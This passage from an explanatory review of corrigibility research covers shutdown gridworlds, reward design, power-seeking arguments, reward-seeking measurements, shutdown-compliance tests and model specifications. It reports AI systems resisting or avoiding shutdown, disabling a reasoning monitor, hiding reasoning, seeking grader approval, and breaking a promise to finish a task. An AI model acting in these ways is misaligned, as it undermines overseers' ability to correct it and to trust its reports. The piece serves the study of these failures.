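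This method needs an extra rule for successors, as utility indifference did, because the forecast leaves out what happens after a shutdown. Hudson extends the agent's right of refusal to every agent it creates and penalizes it for creating any that aren't corrigible. The penalty has to exceed whatever the agent could gain from creating one. This assumes the developers can list the actions that create such agents, but nobody has completely defined what counts as creating an agent.

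### Tests of the transformation

Hudson trained small networks in the shutdown gridworld, which also contained a tile that shut the agent down without using a proper channel. The table shows results from 64 training runs per method, with that tile already off.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with a reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 83% | 0% |
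| Ordinary, unable to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Since the tile requested a shutdown only 90% of the time, 92% is about as high as the figure could be. When nobody could send a proper request, the transformed agents reached the goal in every run, so the method didn't visibly hurt their performance. The option to refuse matters because agents without it mostly learned to prevent the request from arriving. In theory, agents given a large fixed reward for shutdown should have stood on the tile until it shut them down, but they never learned to do this, or even to accept shutdown reliably.

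In another gridworld, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. If they picked supervised unripe fruit, they usually received an update that replaced their policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it about 5% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation (96%), but it worked less well where fruit was scarce (74%).

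Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, while a monitor that they could switch off read their reasoning. With an ordinary goal, two of the models switched the monitor off in most tasks, and the other in about a third. When Hudson asked them to behave as if they were going to disable the monitor, but to leave it running, they almost never switched it off, and the disguised reasoning mentioned earlier nearly disappeared.

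The first result is unsurprising because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. The second is more interesting because an agent that expects no monitoring has no reason to hide anything, and the models reasoned accordingly. The experiment involved no training, forecasts or rewards, so although it shows that these models could follow a description of the transformed goal, it provides little evidence about whether training would produce an agent with that goal.

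A test that trains language models would have to check that they understand the situation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted a set of safety gridworlds into text, including the one on which Hudson's shutdown test is based. In that gridworld, some models appeared to behave safely only because they had misunderstood the environment. In other gridworlds, models of up to 14 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning settled on whatever earned reward first, before they had tried the safe behaviour. Hudson's small networks avoided this problem because they began by practising good routes.

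### When the forecast is wrong or dishonest

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge a plan before seeing its results, while Hudson's method depends on a critic that can predict how well each action would turn out if the agent refused updates. The overseer's task probably gets harder as agents take on work that people understand less well, but a better network may make better forecasts. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* uses the agent's own forecast because the agent would be less capable if a person supplied the forecast instead.

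Accepting always earns more than refusing, however bad the forecast is, because the formula uses the same forecast for both and adds the bonus only for accepting. But a bad forecast can change which action the agent takes. In the gridworld example, suppose the critic was trained on few successful refusals and predicts only 15 for going straight and refusing, when the true value is 24.8. Going straight and accepting then earns 23, and pressing the button and accepting earns 28.2. The agent therefore presses the button, which disables the tile and prevents the request from arriving.

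The critic needs experience of refusals to forecast accurately. When no request arrives, refusing and accepting lead to the same result, so ordinary runs provide much of the data. But the critic can't learn from them what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop and it carries on. In the shutdown gridworld, the agents spent their first 512 practice runs refusing every request. That is harmless there, but few developers would want a capable agent to practise refusing in the real world. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* doubted that this kind of learning would be feasible outside a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of it, and that any method of training powerful agents has the same difficulty.

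*Defining corrigible and useful goals* also says that some refusals must continue to succeed, so that the agent's forecasts stay tied to reality, though Hudson suspects that the frequency of successful refusals could fall towards zero. If 1% of refusals took effect, independently of one another, an agent that always refused would succeed twice in a row once in 10,000 times. That may be tolerable for routine corrections, but less so for an emergency in which the first request has to work.

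Dishonest forecasts are harder to detect. Developers can check a prediction against the result only for the action the agent takes, so a critic could make false predictions about the other actions to steer the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions could also cooperate by choosing predictable actions and overstating their value. Hudson proposes training two critics in a zero-sum competition so that neither benefits from influencing the choice. The gridworld agents used a single critic, and the experiments did not test whether competition would keep a more capable critic honest.

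## Whether training gives the agent the objective that the proofs assume

DReST, MONA, the corrigibility transformation, and the training versions of utility indifference, path-specific objectives and AUP all change the reward. Most of the proofs behind them show that if a policy maximizes the changed reward $R$ in every situation it might meet, it gains nothing by interfering with its shutdown. Training only produces a network that earned a high average reward in the situations it was trained on. The network may not maximize $R$ even in those situations, and if it does, it may still act quite differently in new ones.

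### Equal reward, different behaviour at the off switch

Suppose developers train the coffee robot on the reward that utility indifference recommends, which averages 10 for going straight to the machine and 9 for jamming the off switch first. A network that jams the switch in half of its practice runs averages 9.5. The theorem doesn't cover this network, even though many developers would be happy to stop training at 95% of the maximum reward.

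Suppose two networks both earn the full 10 in a practice kitchen where every off switch is red. Both have learned to fetch coffee, but network A has also learned to leave off switches alone, while network B has learned to avoid touching red things. Network B behaves as if hot coffee were worth 10, lukewarm coffee 9 and touching something red −5, with no compensation for shutdown. The robot then starts work in an office where the off switch is grey.

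| Place | B's score for going straight | B's score for jamming | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen, red switch | 7.00 | 8.82 − 5 = 3.82 | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| Office, grey switch | 7.00 | 8.82 | Goes straight | Jams the switch |

More practice with red switches wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because both already earn the maximum reward. A single practice run with a grey switch would reveal the difference. The developers' correction term was exact, but neither network calculates it in the office.

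### What a reward does to the weights

Turner, who devised AUP, now calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. In Turner's view, a reward is often more like a learning rate that the trainer sets separately for each example. The basic update in policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning on language models, shows what this means:

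$$\Delta\,\text{weights}=\eta\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, $\eta$ is the step size, and the advantage $A$ is how far the reward was above or below average. Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $\eta$ for that example. The reward sets how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. When the reward is above average, the update strengthens whatever computation produced the action, which in network B is the computation that detects red.

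An update of this kind can only strengthen things the network already does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula for predicting which behaviours will grow. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $f$ of the practice runs, with an average advantage $\bar A$, then each batch of training raises its log-weight by

$$\Delta w = c\,f\,\bar A$$

where $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. After fitting the constant on one run, the developers used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The formula is bad news for rare but important behaviour. Suppose finishing the task appears in half of all runs with an advantage of 0.2, while stopping on request appears in one run in 1,000 with an advantage of 1. Training then strengthens finishing the task 100 times as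 fast.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures this effect in games where a key usually works but the agent sometimes has to switch to a hammer. Reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. But where the original model rarely tried the hammer, training cut the probability of trying it by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

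Agents can also settle on a poor strategy when a better one would earn more reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for satisfying simulated needs and had an easy action that reset those needs. They learned to keep using the reset and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more of the same reward. A correct proof about the best policy would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The researchers then searched automatically for a reward function that served the designer's goal better. When they added a free reset that had been absent during the search, agents trained with the chosen reward did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

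Training can even spread a trait that the reward doesn't depend on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training in which the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions had a second trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the actions had it. The changes closely followed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average of a trait changes according to its covariance with reproductive success, or in this case with reward. The coffee robot's training could spread an avoidance of red things in the same way.

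### How many goals fit the training data

None of this shows which objective a network will end up with. One approach is to count the objectives that fit its training. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* dealt only with agents that maximize a given reward and left trained agents to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* then showed that similar results hold for many agents that are far from optimal, provided that changing their target can redirect their choices.

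*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies that result to training. It calls a goal training-compatible if the agent acted in the best possible way for that goal in every situation it met during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

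Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where every state it could reach is also new. The training data contain no information about the value of those states, so swapping the values of two of them gives another goal compatible with training. Suppose one of the states is a charging dock where the agent could stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would collect about 100 times the dock's reward by staying there, but it would collect the reward for shutdown only once.

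| Goal | Value of shutting down | Value of staying at the dock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown worth 500, dock worth 3 | 500 | 300 | Shut down |
| The same values, swapped | 3 | 50,000 | Carry on |

If there are $n$ states like the dock, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different swapped partners that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. Because the argument works for any training reward, it would apply equally to an agent trained with a perfect indifference correction.

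Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a prediction by assuming that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it hardly discounts the future, and that no state has a negative reward. (An agent that expected only losses might prefer to stop.) They present these assumptions as simplifications that they would like later work to relax.

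Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the choice is random. Suppose you come across somebody's albino snake, unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you walk away because you have learned not to steal. Nobody would think that being able to kill the snake or frighten children with it makes you less likely to walk away. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, though, each of these extra options would. Thorstad argues that today's networks learn features such as "theft" and apply them in new situations, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one.

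Thorstad is surely right that the compatible goals aren't equally likely, and 90% shouldn't be read as a forecast. But the CoinRun agent also generalized from a feature it had learned, the end of the level, and that was the wrong feature. Developers can't predict what a network will do at an unfamiliar off switch without knowing which feature it learned, and they can't determine that from good behaviour in training. Thorstad accepts a related worry, that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and thinks adding more would be sensible.

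*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines results of this kind and defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it finds that this idea often predicts little, because in many situations none of the agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which an office agent deciding what to do about one calendar entry doesn't have.

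### Networks that learn what the grader wants

One feature that fits almost any training data is a high score from the grader, which is whatever scores the network's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. About 100 updates could strengthen a habit that helps with only one kind of task, while all 10,000 could strengthen a habit of working out what the grader scores highly and doing that.

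*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, such reasoning dominates by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. The paper gives a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is consistent with Thorstad's claim that some goals are much likelier than others, but the likelier goals needn't be the ones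 the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in a real training run. A network that wants what its developers want and a network that wants the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers changed what the networks believed about the grader:

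1. They wrote thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the network on each set and gave both copies the same tasks.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the network is seeking reward to that extent. The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in early trials with only one party, a network trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would approve, and adopted it. To test the finished method, the researchers trained three networks, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks,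 the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the documents set two other parties against each other.

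In a further test, this time of honesty, the network could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who value honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finished tasks.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
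|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents cut the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty had an effect of its own, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

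This is strong evidence about one family of models, but the effect doesn't seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two training runs differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

A reward-seeking network acts on its beliefs about whatever is grading it now, so it differs from the agent that the proofs describe, even though it does try to earn a high reward. Suppose developers trained the o3 checkpoint with an indifference correction and it later came to believe that its grader rewarded only finished tasks. The correction would then no longer influence its behavior. If it believed that nobody was grading it, the proofs would not show what it would do.

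Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible apply equally to a wider group of motives, which training would favour for much the same reason. Which of these motives a network has could affect whether it accepts shutdown. A network that cared only about its score on the present task might accept being shut down afterwards, while one that cared about keeping its influence might not.

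Penalizing bad behaviour may not remove the motive behind it either. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might respond to a penalty by learning where it applies. A penalty could also hide bad behaviour instead of reducing it. If developers accidentally apply a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer writing about shortcuts, while taking as many as before. Anyone who judged the training by that reasoning would overestimate how well it had worked.

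A model's written reasoning does not always reveal when its actions are aimed at the grader. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints took such actions in 39% to 42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30% to 32%.

### Shutdown tests on deployed models

The other direct evidence comes from asking trained models to shut down. The table gives the share of runs in which the most capable models complied in the maths-problem tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews. The last two rows come from the follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind.

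| What the instructions included | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about complying | 5% to 12% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| A request to comply with shutdown | GPT-5 100%, o3 98%, Grok 4 28% |
| A request to comply even if it interrupts the task | Grok 4 33% |
| A statement that shutdown overrides every other instruction | Grok 4 98% |
| An explanation of how to comply | 100% for three leading models |
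| The reason for the shutdown | 100% for three leading models |

In the last row, the reason given for the shutdown was that the developers would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that valued its own survival would have resisted harder after hearing this, yet the models complied every time. The low figures in the top row therefore look more like the result of conflicting instructions than of a settled aim to keep running, since the models had orders to finish the problems and, at first, no clear orders to stop.

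Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the experiment, that it was one study of one task, and that almost all the resistance that remained after models were plainly asked to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will fight shutdown in a crisis, or that a model that complies in a maths test would also comply in a crisis.

Compliance is also weak evidence of which objective a network has. A network that respects its users would comply with a clear request, and so would one that guesses what a grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating one of their set-ups, which concerned coding style, as a test and choosing the answer that favoured users. A model that can do that can probably do the same with a shutdown request, where the expected answer is much more obvious.

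### Guarantees that don't depend on the learned objective

How badly a gap between the reward and the learned objective damages a technique depends on what its guarantee is about.

| The guarantee is about | Techniques | If the network learned another objective |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy for a reward | Utility indifference, path-specific objectives and AUP when applied in training; DReST; the corrigibility transformation | The guarantee no longer applies |
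| What training reinforces | MONA; decoupled approval | It still holds for the training updates, but the network may acquire the behaviour in another way |
| Which outputs the scaffold lets through | Quantilization and best-of-n; penalties from outside overseers; blocks in the tool layer | It still holds, as long as the network can't change the scaffold |

Techniques in the top row may still work. Cullen and colleagues' language models became less willing to pay for a later shutdown, and Hudson's gridworld agents accepted shutdown. But this evidence comes from experiments, not the theorems, so it applies to new situations only to the extent that they resemble the ones the researchers tested.

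The results in the middle row are more robust. In decoupled approval, tampering with the feedback doesn't change the average update, and the proof makes no assumption about the network's objective. In MONA, a reward that arrives next week can't reinforce what the agent does today. A harmful habit can still spread if it happens to accompany something useful, as the second trait did in the hitchhiking simulation. A network may also have acquired the habit before this training began.

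Best-of-100 selection makes a bad plan at most 100 times as likely as it is under the network alone, whether the network pursues the reward, the grader's approval or nothing in particular. The learned objective still affects which plans the network proposes. Højmark and colleagues treat a monitor that watches a model at work as another grader, and the scaffold's verifier could be one too. If training has taught the calendar agent to look for what a verifier counts, most of its 100 plans may mark every meeting as tentative, and the scaffold will pick one of those.

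## What corrigibility research loses and keeps without separate parts

If an agent's objective, forecasts and search were separate, an engineer could prove properties of its next decision, replace its objective quickly, adjust its caution, see what it expected to happen to itself, and inspect the objectives of any agents it built. With an end-to-end planner, the engineer has to rely on training, prompting or outside checks for each of these. This loss matters less if no one ever had these abilities for an agent capable enough to resist correction.

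### Five losses

The indifference proof covers every decision an explicit agent makes, including those in situations nobody has tested. Suppose the office replaces the Friday review with a pause button on a web page. Once an engineer adds the new button to the definition of a press, the proof applies from the first day. If the agent is instead a network trained with the Friday review, the office can only test it. If 3,000 trial runs with the new button show no interference, the true rate of interference is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such runs, and even then the result would cover only situations like those in the trials.

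An engineer also loses the ability to replace an objective without retraining. One of the agents in Holtman's paper on counterfactual planning has an input terminal through which people can improve its reward function while it runs. If they raise the penalty for a missed review, the new value replaces the old one in the agent's next decision. A language-model agent responds to a new instruction just as quickly, and often that is enough. But the instruction adds to what the network learned in training rather than replacing it. If training taught the agent to clear out entries that nobody attends, and it is then instructed to keep reviews, the habit still applies to any review it fails to recognize.

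Settings such as $\lambda$ and $q$ control caution numerically. In the AUP example, an engineer could work out in advance which values of $\lambda$ would keep the coffee robot from smashing the vase. In a network trained with an impact penalty, $\lambda$ has no effect after training. Making the SafeLife agent more cautious would have required retraining it for millions of steps. A user can ask a language model to be careful, or very careful, but nobody knows whether the second request halves its side effects or changes nothing. The scaffold can still apply $\lambda$ or $q$ to a list of plans.

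Fourth, researchers lose the ability to read what the agent expects to happen to itself. Holtman describes an alarm that uses these forecasts. Sensors guard a zone around the computer that runs the agent, and the alarm adds up the forecast probability of a break-in at every step from 50 to 500 steps ahead. If the forecast under the agent's plan is 0.1% at each of those 451 steps, the total is 0.45, which could trigger the alarm well before anything happened. Forecasts read the same way would show that an explicit calendar agent expected a 30% chance of suspension if it moved the project meeting and 2% if it deleted the review. A language-model agent will produce similar figures if asked, but its choice may not depend on them.

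The last loss concerns agents that create or direct other agents. If both agents had explicit objectives, an engineer could at least compare the two line by line. In many current systems, one agent assigns tasks to several others and combines their results (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the calendar agent has instructions never to remove the review, and tells a second agent to delete everything nobody attends. The second agent may never see the original instruction. The scaffold can copy it into every prompt, but this shows only that the second agent received it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the 2026 paper by Syed and colleagues, adds that interacting agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying each one alone.

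This is probably the smallest of the five losses, because separate parts don't solve the problem either. Utility indifference did not solve the successor problem, and Holtman calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved. Nayebi (2026) also proves, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a program could also solve the halting problem by deciding whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

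### Abilities that researchers never had

The 2015 paper gives some reason to think the loss is smaller. Soares and colleagues had no working agent whose parts they could edit, and they stressed that they did not expect to use these techniques to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents. They also suggested that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization, though they didn't know what could replace it.

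Utility indifference combines a normal utility function, $U_N$, with a shutdown utility function, $U_S$. Corrigibility researchers had no $U_N$ they trusted, and they could not write a $U_S$ for an agent told to shut down with a building half finished. A current language model can make a sensible attempt at "make the site safe, then stop" without anyone defining safe shutdown mathematically. It can work out that a crane should lower its load first and that dismantling the walls would go too far.

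Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but said they were not close to formalizing the idea. A language model can explain the idea fluently and apply it to an example. In that sense, researchers have replaced a precise formula that lacked two inputs with an imprecise system that can supply rough versions of both.

An agent can know what goal its programmers intended and still prefer its own, as Soares and colleagues pointed out. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, illustrated this with contraception in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. People understand that evolution gave them a desire for sex because it led to children, but this knowledge doesn't stop them from using birth control. So language models seem to have made shutdown much easier to specify, but the problem of motivating an agent to comply remains.

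### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms proposes to deal with motivation by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Earlier proposals started with a useful objective, such as curing cancer, and added corrigibility as a constraint. Harms thinks this is fragile because the agent still has reasons to get around the constraint in pursuit of its objective. A purely corrigible agent would tidy the calendar because the administrators had asked it to, and would lose nothing if they cancelled the job or switched the agent off. It would also work in careful, low-impact ways and report problems without being asked.

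This approach doesn't need separate parts, at least in its practical form. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) outlines several ways to train a language model towards it:

- People, or other language models, could compare answers by how well they keep humans informed and in control, and developers could train a reward model on those comparisons.
- Developers could write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and improve its own answers, and limit it to corrigibility.
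- Testers could search for prompts that make the model resist correction, and developers could then train on the failures.
- Developers could define corrigibility mathematically and use the formula as a reward in simulations.

The last option has already run into a problem. Harms had proposed to measure a person's power as how well a set of values fares when the person acts on those values, minus how well the same values fare when the person acts on different ones. Harms later realized that an AI could raise its score by making the second quantity as bad as possible. It would serve people whose actions didn't reflect their real values, and ruin the world for people whose actions did, which is the normal case. Arbital's rule about negative signs is meant to prevent this kind of error, and Harms has discarded the formula.

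Harms also used to hope that a nearly corrigible agent would help developers find and fix its remaining faults. Harms is now less sure, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the network, and the visible faults might disappear long before the hidden ones. Jeremy Gillen, who debates Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that the approach would make a superintelligent system behave better if developers tried it early enough to matter.

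When speaking to Wiblin, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested the idea, and called the plan extremely dangerous compared with slowing down AI development. An agent with no values of its own would also be only as good as the people in charge of it. Developers could test the central prediction by training one copy of a model on corrigibility alone and another on corrigibility plus the usual goals, then comparing how the two respond to an unfamiliar way of shutting them down.

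### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have taken the mixed approach that Harms warns against. In their published specifications, they ask models to support correction and also to be honest, useful and considerate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models need good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

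A new section covers much of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and flag any sign that they are misaligned or that somebody has compromised the oversight. Three other rules in the new version resemble parts of the older techniques:

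- Models must not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This addresses the calendar agent that asks a second agent to delete the review.
- They must treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. An agent that followed this rule would not wreck a real calendar because it mistook the office for a test.
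- They should control their side effects and tell people about them. OpenAI has moved this rule to a level that users can explicitly override. In terms of AUP, OpenAI now sets the default value of $\lambda$, and a user can set it to zero.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles of action. The constitution still gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object and may refuse to take part, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. The reason given is that training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values without Claude noticing. This is close to the understanding that Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to have, but it is an argument in ordinary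 language rather than a property of a decision rule.

The best evidence for specifications is that written instructions often change what models do, as they did in the shutdown tests with maths problems. This supports putting clear rules in a model's prompt, but it is weaker evidence that training a model on a long document will make it follow the document when nobody repeats the relevant part. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Reuters in reporting that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

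Mowshowitz also criticizes many of the new examples because their considerations all point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Friday review would be a useful hard case because the entry looks obsolete and no one has mentioned oversight. A model could fully accept the rule about supporting shutdown and still delete the entry in good faith if it didn't see that the rule applied.

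### Planning in an altered world

Other researchers would keep at least some parts of the agent explicit. One of the most fully specified designs is Holtman's counterfactual planning, in which the agent learns a world model from experience and plans in an altered copy of it. A button, a time limit, or a limit on how much expected utility its plan achieves can stop the real agent. None of these exists in the altered copy, so the planner has no direct reason to prevent a shutdown.

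The third mechanism is unusual because it deliberately limits the agent's power. Suppose a paperclip factory normally makes 5,000 paperclips a day, and the agent finds a plan that it expects to make five million. The plan may involve a brilliant invention or a takeover of the steel industry. Either way, the agent stops before taking the first step, and people can inspect the plan.

The design makes indifference usable without a correction term. The world model must be separate from the planner so that an engineer can control what the planner uses, but Holtman allows the model to be almost a black box, in which people can recognize only the predicted sensor readings. This allowance matters because a learned model of a complicated world will probably be hard to read even in a modular agent.

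Holtman also lists ways in which the agent could still go wrong. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening people until they help to make them. In its altered world the button cannot stop it, but the simulated people may still give in more readily if they can't reach the button. The agent then has an indirect reason to block access to the real one. It might also tamper with the sensor that counts paperclips. Holtman would cap the reward that any count can earn, and penalize any detected intrusion near the sensor. If the most the agent could gain is $B$ and the penalty is $200B$, even a scheme with a 99% chance of escaping detection is a bad bet, since the expected penalty is

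$$0.01 \times 200B = 2B$$

A very large penalty might lead the agent to use its resources to defend the sensor against everyone else. So Holtman adds a decoy button, protected by a weaker alarm, that gives the agent more reward than it could gain by tampering. An agent that finds a way to fool the alarms should go to the decoy first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The altered world doesn't contain that shutdown, so the agent doesn't anticipate it.

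Planning for the wrong world can have strange effects. In earlier simulations of the agent with the input terminal, the people in its altered world had no working terminal and attacked the agent, which affected how it behaved in the real world. Holtman's 2021 paper defines the agents mathematically and explains how engineers could build them by adapting existing learning systems, but it doesn't show how well they would perform at a difficult task. Holtman thinks the version with the three stopping mechanisms would be straightforward to add even to a learner without a world model. For other versions, developers could in theory reward an ordinary network for copying the planner's choices, but this might take too much training to be practical. It would also bring back the gap between the reward and what the network learns.

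### Five values in a fixed order

Nayebi keeps the objective explicit by splitting it into five weighted parts. The agent is rewarded for waiting for approval before it acts, leaving people's access to the off switch unchanged, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact score is a version of AUP for agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the other four parts.

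Here is how this might work for the calendar agent, with weights that satisfy Nayebi's conditions if task scores run from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact worth preventing scores −0.5:

| Value | Weight | Delete the review at once | Propose deleting it and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 15 | −1 | 1 |
| Access to the off switch | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Low impact | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
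| Task | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | −19 | 23.5 |

The agent proposes the deletion and waits. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single step always does this, always tells the truth and never interferes with the switch. Another theorem allows for errors:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{control}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

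The agent fails if it acts without approval, shuts itself down unasked, lies or has an impact it should have avoided. Each $\Delta$ is a safety margin that depends on the weights, and here the three margins are 6, 8 and 1. The two errors are how far the planner falls short of the best policy and how far the learned utility departs from the intended one. If the second bracket is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 1.3%.

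The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error across all possible situations. A network that learned the five values might be accurate on average but badly wrong about an unfamiliar off switch, and the theorem would then guarantee very little. Separating the values removes the conflict between safety and the task, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned each value correctly.

The theorem for longer tasks has a more serious limitation. It requires every margin to be larger than

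$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score. The third margin can't exceed the weight on low impact, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The AUP gridworld agents used a discount factor of 0.996. Even for a very short-sighted agent, the bound weakens quickly. With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten steps, it multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion. The single-step result looks sound and useful as a design, but the proof does not cover an agent that plans ahead.

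Nayebi proposes that each agent copy all five values into any agent it creates, which directly addresses the fifth loss. The work is entirely theoretical, and Nayebi says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. To use it, developers would have to learn the five values separately, estimate how the world would change if the agent did nothing, and keep the weights out of the agent's reach.

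### Explicit models of the world

Three broader programmes would supply an explicit world model, and each would help with different techniques.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain its observations and assign each theory a probability, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Developers could place it between an agent and its tools and ask how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. It could also supply the forecasts that path-specific objectives and impact penalties need, such as what will happen to the Friday review if the agent does nothing. It wouldn't supply the correction for utility indifference, because that depends on what the agent itself expects to lose. The proposal was a research plan and included no performance measurements for a complete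 system.

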